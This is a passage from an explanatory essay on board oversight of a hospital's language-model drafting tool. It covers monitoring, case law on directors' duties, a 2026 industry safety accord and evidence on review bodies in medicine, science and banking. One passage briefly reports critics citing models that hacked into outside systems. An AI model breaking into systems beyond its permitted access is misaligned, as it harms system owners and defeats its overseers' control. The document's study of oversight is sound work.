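By the time the hospital has one working drafting tool, it will probably be using the same model for a dozen other tasks. Checking each use separately is expensive and can miss a weakness they share. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, in which the organisation groups its uses by the ability they depend on, such as summarising, translating or classifying, and tracks each ability across its group.

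In an imagined example, an institution uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and produce discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each use, but too seldom for anyone to see a pattern. When the institution combines the reports from all three uses, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It adds a step that shortens the input, and the outputs improve in all three uses.

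Pooling results across tools can reveal a rise in errors that is too small to stand out in any one tool. Suppose each of three tools normally leaves out something important in 2 of every 400 sampled outputs, and this month the team finds 4 such outputs in each tool's sample of 400. For any one tool, 4 or more would turn up by chance about one month in seven, so that count alone would be little cause for concern. But the team would expect only 6 across all three tools, and 12 or more would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time.

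The proposal has not been tested in a trial, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. Nobody has a complete list of abilities or settled thresholds for them. Many of the measures still need human reviewers, and if model judges replace them, those judges must be checked too. A fix that helps one tool may not help another. Some staff will also develop private uses that never appear on the dashboard.

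Pooling can also hide a failure. If the portal tool starts leaving out warnings while two larger tools improve, the combined rate for summarising may not change. Kellogg and colleagues expect separate monitoring to continue for very risky uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no human check. Clinicians do check the hospital drafting tool's output, but they may miss most of the omissions, so the team should keep sampling that tool separately.

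## What must the governing board do to show due diligence?

A governing board shows due diligence over a language model by learning how the model could cause harm, recording what the board decided and why, and rechecking those risks for as long as the model is in use. This duty continues after the hospital signs the contract, unlike the investigation a buyer makes before a purchase, which lawyers also call "due diligence".

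The hospital's directors oversee the tool but do not manage it. They set limits on harm and act when the results are bad. A director who wrote the model's instructions or graded its drafts would later have to judge her own work. Directors also lack the time to manage the tool. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes them as part-time overseers who meet periodically and rely heavily on the information presented to them. Much of a board's diligence is therefore arranging to hear things that managers might not volunteer.

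### What American courts expect of directors

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so that state's courts have shaped the law on directors' duties. In an oversight case, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any money they recover goes to the company.

The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a health care company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. It said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. The judge called this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

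Delaware's Supreme Court adopted that reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court dismissed the case because the board had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though the system had failed. Directors are liable only if they set up no reporting system at all or consciously ignore the one they have. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. The court treated such a failure as disloyalty to the company, and a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

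*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could get past the first stage of such a case. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the minutes contained no record of them telling the board. Blue Bell pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections. The court held that these were not a system for the board itself to monitor safety, which was central to a company that made only ice cream. A hospital board could make the same mistake by assuming that having an oversight team is enough.

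The Boeing case (2021) followed two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. A Delaware court let the shareholders' main claim proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss safety regularly, and that it treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a reason to investigate the aircraft.

In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the courts assumed that the allegations were true and decided only that the cases could proceed. The cases then settled for $60 million and $237.5 million, respectively, so neither company's directors lost at trial. The prospect of such a settlement is a strong reason for a board to keep records, but the legal standard is still very low. If the hospital's directors read a report every quarter but failed to notice that clinicians were missing more errors, they would almost certainly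 not be liable under *Caremark*. They would be at much greater risk if they had never asked for a report on patient safety, or had received three reports of dangerous drafts and knowingly done nothing.

### How far the cases reach a language model

None of these cases involved a language model, although the Boeing crashes did involve software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The reasoning fits best where a model affects something central to the organisation and the law regulates the risk. Patient safety at a hospital meets both conditions. The board wouldn't need a committee just for the drafting tool, but its ordinary safety reports should cover the tool.

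The reasoning is less certain to apply where a model is dangerous but no law has been broken. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds, after hackers had used its product to break into customers' systems. The court observed that successful oversight claims had typically involved violations of law, and it found no sign of bad faith. A developer's directors could make a similar argument about a model that harms people in ways no statute covers. That argument weakens as legislatures regulate the most powerful models.

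Many American hospitals are nonprofits with no shareholders, so the state's attorney general would usually have to bring a case against their directors. A patient injured by a wrong dose could sue the hospital for negligence without proving anything about the board.

British law requires more of directors. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge expected of someone in that role. A director who has greater knowledge must meet a correspondingly higher standard. A doctor on the board of a private British hospital company would therefore have to notice medical problems in a report that an accountant might miss. The company cannot excuse a director's negligence in advance.

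British courts applied similar principles after Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 because a trader in Singapore had hidden enormous losses. A judge disqualified three former directors of Barings group companies from running companies for several years. He explained that directors have a continuing duty to understand the business, and that they may delegate work but must still supervise it. The case did not require proof of bad faith. In practice, the difference from Delaware is smaller than it sounds, because shareholders in Britain seldom sue directors. The government brought the Barings case, and it sought disqualification rather than damages.

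### What the board decides and what it hears

The hospital's board should keep only a few decisions for itself:

- whether a model may do a new kind of work, such as drafting medical advice or acting before anyone has read its output
- the limits on harm, including the lowest share of planted errors that clinicians may catch
- the oversight team's charter and annual budget, and who chairs the team
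- whether to overrule the team when it refuses a tool

Managers and the team can decide everything else. The full board may have only ten minutes for AI at each meeting, and a few directors who know the subject will ask better questions than a full board that has skimmed a summary. The board should therefore ask its patient safety committee to read the reports closely.

| What the board receives | When | From whom |
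|---|---|---|
| One-page report on each high-risk tool | Every quarter, a week before the meeting | Chair of the oversight team |
| Notice of an injury, a privacy breach or a fault that could affect many patients | Within 24 hours | Chair of the oversight team |
| Notice that a manager has overridden or postponed something the team required | Within a week | Chief medical officer, with the team's objection attached |
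| Check that approvals, tests and suspensions followed the rules | Every year | Head of internal audit |

The team's chair should send the quarterly report directly to the committee. Executives can add comments but shouldn't be able to edit her text. Otherwise, a result she called "below the limit" might reach the directors as "an area for continued focus".

### A one-page report

This report covers months seven to nine of the drafting tool's use in the two pilot clinics, which switched to the supplier's newer model in the previous quarter. The board had set a minimum catch rate of 60% for planted errors.

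| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Limit or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts written | 6,000 | 6,000 | No limit |
| Drafts sent unchanged | 44% | 31% | No limit |
| Harmful replies in a random sample of 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted wrong facts that clinicians caught | 60 of 75 (80%) | 61 of 75 (81%) | At least 60% |
| Planted missing warnings that clinicians caught | 36 of 75 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | At least 60% |
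| Harmful replies known to have reached patients | 2, no injuries | 1, no injury | 3.6 forecast |
| Team's conditions met on time | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | All |
| Clinicians' time saved | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours forecast |
| Oversight team's time | 165 hours | 165 hours | 165 hours budgeted |

A few sentences follow the table. The nurse on the team objects that the new drafts are too long to read properly at the end of a shift. The team doesn't know whether patients who write in Spanish still wait longer, because the clinics haven't supplied the figures. The board must decide whether the model may confirm appointments without anyone reading the messages first.

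The most important figure is 48%. If the report had combined the two kinds of planted error, clinicians would have caught 96 of 150, or 64%, and the tool would have passed. If clinicians were reading as carefully as before, a change as large as the fall from 63% to 48% would happen by chance about one time in 14. But clinicians are also sending more drafts unchanged, and the nurse has offered a plausible reason. The committee should ask for shorter drafts and a new test before it considers letting the model act alone.

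By the rule of three, finding no harmful replies in a sample of 600 means the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, or about 30 of the quarter's 6,000 replies. The two known cases are only those that somebody noticed, so there may be others.

The last two rows show that the pilot takes more staff time than it saves. At 30 seconds saved per draft, the tool would have to write about 6,600 drafts a month to make up for the team's 55 hours, and it now writes 2,000. That can be reasonable for a trial, but the shortfall also gives managers a reason to expand quickly, which directors should remember when considering a proposal to add clinics.

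### Questions for a good report

Directors need to question good results as well as bad ones, which they usually question unprompted. A tool can look safe when nobody has examined it closely enough. The committee could start by asking who chose the sample and which messages were excluded. If the team sampled only replies sent on weekdays, the result does not cover weekends, when fewer clinicians are working.

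The committee should also ask what result would have led the team to suspend the tool. It can ask which measures have been dropped since the last report, because managers rarely falsify a bad figure but may replace it with a different one. It can also ask which recommendations managers refused and who disagreed with the report's conclusion.

At least once a year, a director should pick one reassuring figure and ask to see the evidence behind it. For the 80% catch rate, she might read ten of the drafts with planted errors. If the errors are absurd, such as a dose of 5,000 tablets, the test was too easy.

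Jørgensen suggests that AI could raise the standard of diligence, because directors can now analyse information that only managers used to have. Courts might ask what a director could have found out, as well as what she knew. This is a prediction, not current law, and Jørgensen works for a firm that serves boards. But a director could already give a model the year's 300 complaints and ask for patterns that the quarterly report missed. She would need the privacy officer's permission before uploading the complaints, and would have to check the model's answer against them.

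### Meetings without executives, and the minutes

The committee should meet separately with the team's chair and the head of internal audit every quarter, without executives present. These meetings should take place even when nobody has a complaint. If the chair had to request one, the chief medical officer would know something was wrong and might guess who had spoken up. Regular meetings also let staff raise concerns without going through managers who want to move faster. This could have helped the OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went to executives in a hurry to release models.

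The board can ask a few direct questions in fifteen minutes. Did anyone ask you to change the report? Has a department refused you data? Is there a tool you would switch off if the decision were yours alone?

The minutes should record what the directors read, what they asked, what they decided and why, and who must do what by when. "The committee noted the AI report" would be nearly useless to an auditor. A better entry would be: "The committee asked why clinicians caught fewer missing warnings. The chair thought longer drafts were the likely cause. The committee postponed the appointments proposal and asked for a new test by 1 March." The next meeting should begin with the result of that test.

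Minutes matter in court because shareholders can often obtain them before they sue. In *Marchand*, it helped the shareholders that the minutes did not mention food safety. A board that heard a warning and acted on it is much better off with a record of both, although some lawyers advise boards to write very little in case the minutes later prove that directors knew of a warning. The minutes should also be accurate. Describing a "robust discussion" that never happened does not protect patients, and it could embarrass the directors if one of them has to testify.

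### The White House accord

Some of the largest AI developers have promised to set up board committees of this kind. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

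- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

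The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The board committee has a similar job to the hospital's patient safety committee, but Mascellino's summary doesn't mention any power to stop a release.

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors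 have no deadline to finish their work, so a committee could first meet without audit results to discuss.

Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises him on AI, credited Trump in a post on X with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety. Huang said companies earn trust through safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

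Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so costs money. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, questioned the faith in self-policing after models had hacked into outside systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that each company can define the scope and scale of its own oversight.

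Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects more narrowly that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding evaluator or the firm that designed its controls. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. It would also be fairly easy to close, since financial auditors have had rules on independence for decades.

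OpenAI has partly addressed this problem for itself. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. They don't bind the other five signatories, whose auditors may work under very different terms.

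### What twelve developers had promised

Before the accord, few developers had published plans for this kind of board oversight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

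Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Most companies could therefore improve substantially by adopting rules that a competitor has already published.

Stelling and colleagues found board-level risk committee oversight at only three companies: OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this criterion. It is generous to count Anthropic, which scored 25% because its board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee. Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all scored 10% or less, so the accord's promise of a board committee would change most at these four companies.

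The study also found that none of the twelve had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. If that is still true when the accord's auditors start work, a board committee might see only the findings that managers allow through. The committee could prevent this by having the auditors report to it directly.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score badly despite good private practices, or score well while ignoring its own policy. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and they published the reasoning behind every score.

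Some of the policies have changed. Anthropic published an additional compliance framework in December 2025 and replaced its main policy in February 2026, so the company's scores describe an old version. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies weakened their promises over time without a clear explanation. For example, xAI's draft included specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. The standards due in January may lead to further revisions.

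### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over a model. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit that controls the company and could halt a release. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, likewise says the committee has the final say on new models. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

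The committee's newest member is Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Appointing someone with this view makes real challenge more likely. Christiano wants developers to be judged by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but the committee is hard to assess in this way. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents when Сизов wrote, and the public can't see how often the committee has refused or delayed a model.

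Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, works more indirectly. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic also had to consult the trust about policy changes and send it safety reports and deployment decisions before a release. Stelling and colleagues gave this a score of 75% and found no other company with a clear oversight body outside its board.

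The trust can replace directors who neglect safety, but that takes time. OpenAI's committee can act faster by stopping a model, though its members belong to the organisation they oversee. A hospital could combine the two approaches by allowing its patient safety committee to keep a tool out of use and letting an outside body, such as a patients' council, choose one of the committee's members.

### How many boards oversee AI?

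The best recent figures come from *Corporate AI Governance* (2026) by IVADO, a research consortium led by the Université de Montréal. It covers the TSX 60, an index of 60 large companies on the Toronto stock exchange. In 2026, 87% of them reported direct board oversight of AI, up from 58% in 2025. The share that called AI a significant risk rose from 75% to 93%, but few gave details of what they do about that risk. The companies reported this themselves, so the 87% could include both boards that discussed AI for an hour and boards that review test results every quarter. The figures are also weak evidence about smaller companies or nonprofit hospitals.

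Evidence on directors' expertise is much weaker. In Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, lawyers at Alston & Bird say most companies lack directors who understand AI well enough to oversee it, but this is the opinion of a firm that advises boards. Jørgensen cites a survey in which 49% of directors were reviewing which board decisions should stay with people. That figure concerns directors' own use of AI, not their ability to oversee a company's systems.

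IVADO's first recommendation is to define what directors need to know about AI and teach it to them. The hospital could do some of this in an hour by giving its directors the 20 drafts with planted errors that new members of the oversight team have to read. Directors who have missed a few errors themselves will more easily understand what a catch rate of 48% means.

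## Do similar review bodies in medicine, science and finance work?

Older review bodies in medicine, science and finance change many of the decisions they examine, but researchers have rarely shown that this makes anyone safer, partly because few studies have had a design that could show it.

### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

When the hospital's oversight team stops a tool that would have sent out wrong doses, there is no record of the injuries it prevented. Neither the team nor a director deciding whether the team is worth its 55 hours a month can count them.

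Comparing hospitals that have a team with hospitals that don't is unreliable, because careful hospitals are more likely to set one up. They probably also have more nurses and better records, and either could explain a lower rate of injury. The comparison can also wrongly make a team look harmful. A hospital may set up a team because one of its tools has already hurt somebody, and a hospital that reads 200 replies a month will record more bad ones than a hospital that reads none.

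Counts of meetings or approvals measure only activity. Fifty approvals in a year could mean careful reviews or quick signatures. Fifty refusals would also be hard to interpret, since some of the rejected tools might have helped patients.

To measure the effect of review, a study needs a comparison group that differs only in the review it gets, and a measure of harm that doesn't come from the reviewers. A health system with 40 clinics could randomly assign 20 to start with full oversight of their drafting tool, while the other 20 relied on the supplier's tests and clinicians' reading for the first six months. Outside readers would then judge a sample of replies for harm without knowing which clinic had sent them.

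Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose oversight halves the rate of harmful replies, from $p_1 = 0.002$ to $p_2 = 0.001$. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, the number of replies the readers need from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 23{,}500.$$

At three minutes a reply, both groups together would take about 2,350 hours. Using planted errors would take far less time. If oversight raised the share of planted errors that clinicians catch from 60% to 75%, about 150 planted drafts per group would be enough to detect the increase. However, the study would then measure missed errors, which can lead to harm, rather than harm itself. Both sample sizes would also have to be somewhat larger in practice, because replies from the same clinic tend to resemble each other.

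When researchers can't assign teams at random, they can compare changes over time between groups that gain a team and groups that don't. Suppose harmful replies fall from 30 to 18 per 10,000 in clinics that gain a team, and from 28 to 24 in clinics that don't. The estimated effect is $(18-30)-(24-28) = -8$ per 10,000, because a drop of 4 would probably have happened anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers have used it to study banks and breast cancer care, and those studies deserve more weight than most of the others.

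### Research ethics committees

For more than half a century, research ethics committees, such as the American institutional review boards, have decided whether studies involving people can begin. Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of research on the American boards found 43 studies, none of which had tested whether the boards were effective. The studies covered topics such as how long reviews took, how boards interpreted the regulations and how much their decisions varied.

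This gap remained in 2023, when a US Government Accountability Office report called for an examination of the boards' effectiveness. Researchers don't agree on what to measure. Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes the first systematic analysis of instruments for rating these boards, which covered ten instruments, and observes that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to research projects. Many existing standards are about procedure, so a board can meet them without anyone learning whether it protected participants.

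Researchers know more about consistency, because several boards sometimes review the same study plan. Lee Green and colleagues needed approval at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs for one observational study. They reported in 2006 that one site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a shortened review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. A committee can add risk without noticing, for example by requiring signed consent forms for an otherwise anonymous survey, where the forms may be the only record of who took part.

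In an experiment published in 1982, Goldman and Katz sent three deliberately flawed protocols to the review boards of university medical schools. The 22 boards that took part applied ethical, scientific and consent standards inconsistently. Some variation between boards is reasonable, since local patients and laws differ, but two boards can't both be right if one finds a study harmless enough to skip review and the other finds it too dangerous to allow.

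According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, Lidz and colleagues recorded what was discussed in 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, and in 21% of reviews of research involving more than minimal risk, nobody discussed how to reduce it. The discussions are imperfect evidence of what the panels considered, because members may have read the plan beforehand and found nothing to question. Still, a form is easier to correct than a research design, and the hospital's team could likewise spend forty minutes on the notice that tells patients about the model and five on missing warnings.

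Research hasn't settled whether ethics committees protect people. The notorious experiments that doctors carried out before the committees existed give some support to their defenders. But laws, professional norms and press scrutiny all changed over the same decades, and nobody can separate the committees' effect from the rest. After fifty years of compulsory review, that is a poor result for a system that has taken up so much of researchers' time.

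### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested how much expert judgement depends on who does the judging. In 2014 its organisers sent about 10% of submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

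The organisers repeated the test in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Reviewers didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier for the hospital's two readers, was therefore

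$$\kappa = 1-\frac{0.230}{0.351} \approx 0.34.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.31 for 2014. The committees did better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Some of this disagreement is less alarming because many papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain near misses as agreement, the disagreement fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous, so one committee's unanimity seems to be weak evidence that its decision is right.

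*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews for another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. Its simulation of two committees gave a result close to the 2021 figure, so the 2021 finding is probably not specific to NeurIPS.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}.$$

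Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. With $b_j$ removed, the other two terms had almost equal variance (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

They also warn that consistent decisions can be consistently wrong. For example, two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly. As a rough check on correctness, they counted each paper's citations after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they found published elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad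 at picking out the best. That is mildly encouraging for an oversight team, whose main job is to spot bad proposals, though citations measure influence rather than safety.

In the 2021 experiment, reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which is closer to the team's own task. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were not flagging at random, but each committee still left out most of the papers the other flagged. A hazard log written by one group will probably have similar gaps. For a high-risk tool, the hospital could have two groups list hazards separately and then combine the lists.

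A second review also caught serious mistakes. The organisers normally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four of the 882 papers for such flaws after one committee had recommended accepting them.

### Risk management at banks

Banks are easier to study than ethics committees, because the large ones publish their losses and the market prices their shares every day. The best-known study is by Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, who examined 72 listed American bank holding companies, which are firms that own banks. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts from company filings:

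- whether the company had a chief risk officer responsible for risk across the whole business
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

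They combined the six facts into a risk management index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the data as possible, so they didn't have to decide how much each fact should count. The index mostly measures standing and attention, which overlap with the "influence" that bank regulators look for in effective challenge.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the statistical model. For an average company, that would reduce the average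 fall on its worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

Having a chief risk officer can't explain which companies did well in the crisis, because by 2008 every company in the sample had one. In 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of them. Ellul and Yerramilli also examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. Committee quality seemed to account for most of the link with bad loans and tail risk in the crisis. But neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk over the longer period when they compared each company only with itself.

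The obvious objection is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Some of the study's own evidence supports this. Companies that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years. If they had learned from their losses, one would expect them to have strengthened it more than others did, but they didn't, so bank culture seems hard to change.

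Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in two ways. First, they compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that stays fixed. Second, they predicted each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, assuming that those companies' changes wouldn't directly affect its own later losses. The link with tail risk held in both tests. The assumption could still fail if companies of similar size were also changing their business in similar ways, and Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that separating the effect of risk management from a bank's changing appetite for risk is very difficult.

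The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues found no evidence that either requirement affected how risky banks were.

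*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) compares banks that the law forced to change with banks that had already complied, before and after the change. It also compares forced banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks below it. Across 120 versions of the analysis, the requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. If the requirement had no effect and the tests used the common 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce significant results in about 2.5% of versions in each direction. The versions overlap heavily, so the 14% is not good evidence that committees make banks riskier, but the results show little sign of a benefit.

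*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at banks that the law had forced to adopt a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially when the members knew more about risk. The results for these banks were still mixed, since they had smaller extreme losses but more volatile share prices. Large banks that already had a committee in 2006 came through the financial crisis no better than those without one.

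A risk committee may work only when the board wants it. Alternatively, banks may adopt one when they have complicated risks to manage, so forcing one on a simpler bank adds little. Stulz and colleagues favour the second explanation. They also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, who described active monitoring rather than rubber-stamping, though chairs might be expected to describe their own committees favourably. The chairs estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time.

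A bank may also take more risk because it trusts its controls, so an effective committee may not lower total risk. Similarly, if a good oversight team gave the hospital's managers the confidence to launch ten tools instead of two, the total number of harmful replies might rise while the rate per tool fell. The board would need to see both figures.

### Cancer meetings

In many countries, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses meet regularly to discuss patients with cancer and recommend treatment. These multidisciplinary team meetings, or tumour boards, are one of the most widely studied forms of group review in medicine. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* (Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 41 studies with about 82,000 patients.

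The share of plans that the meetings changed varied widely between studies, from 1.6% to 58%. The weighted average was 16% for colorectal cancer, 27% for prostate cancer and 53% for lung cancer, and the single breast cancer study reported 42%. In a separate American study, which *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* includes, the meeting recommended different surgery for 77 of 149 breast cancer patients.

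Changing a plan does not necessarily improve it. The NeurIPS committees would have changed about half of each other's acceptances, and not all of those changes would have been corrections. Kočo and colleagues add that the doctor who wrote the original plan often attended the meeting, and in some studies also judged whether the plan had changed.

Survival is a better measure. Twelve of the studies in the review found significantly higher survival with meetings, and three found no significant difference, but Kočo and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality in 2 of the 41 studies and very low in the other 39. One study compared patients from 2001 to 2010 at a hospital that introduced meetings in 2007. New drugs arrived during the same period, so later patients might have lived longer even without meetings. In studies that compare patients from the same years, patients have to live long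 enough to reach the meeting, so the group with meetings excludes some of the sickest people.

Kesson and colleagues' 2012 study of 13,722 women with breast cancer in Scotland has a better design. It compares Greater Glasgow, which introduced multidisciplinary care in 1995, with neighbouring areas that did not. Deaths from breast cancer were 11% higher in Glasgow than in those areas before the change and 18% lower afterwards, a relative improvement of about a quarter (0.82/1.11 = 0.74). Glasgow may have improved its cancer services in other ways at the same time, but a general advance in treatment should have helped its neighbours too.

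There is almost no randomised evidence. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* found only one trial, of 88 patients with suspected lung cancer. The trial showed no significant difference in quality of life after six weeks or in survival after two years, but it was much too small to establish whether the meetings help. If 30% of patients survived under ordinary care, the meetings would have had to raise survival to nearly 60% for a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The trial also tested the meetings together with a faster, centralised route to diagnosis.

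Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* cites a 2008 review on lung cancer that found weak evidence that meetings improved survival and stronger evidence that they changed treatment. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026) write in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* that the benefits are still insufficiently studied, partly because researchers lack suitable comparison groups.

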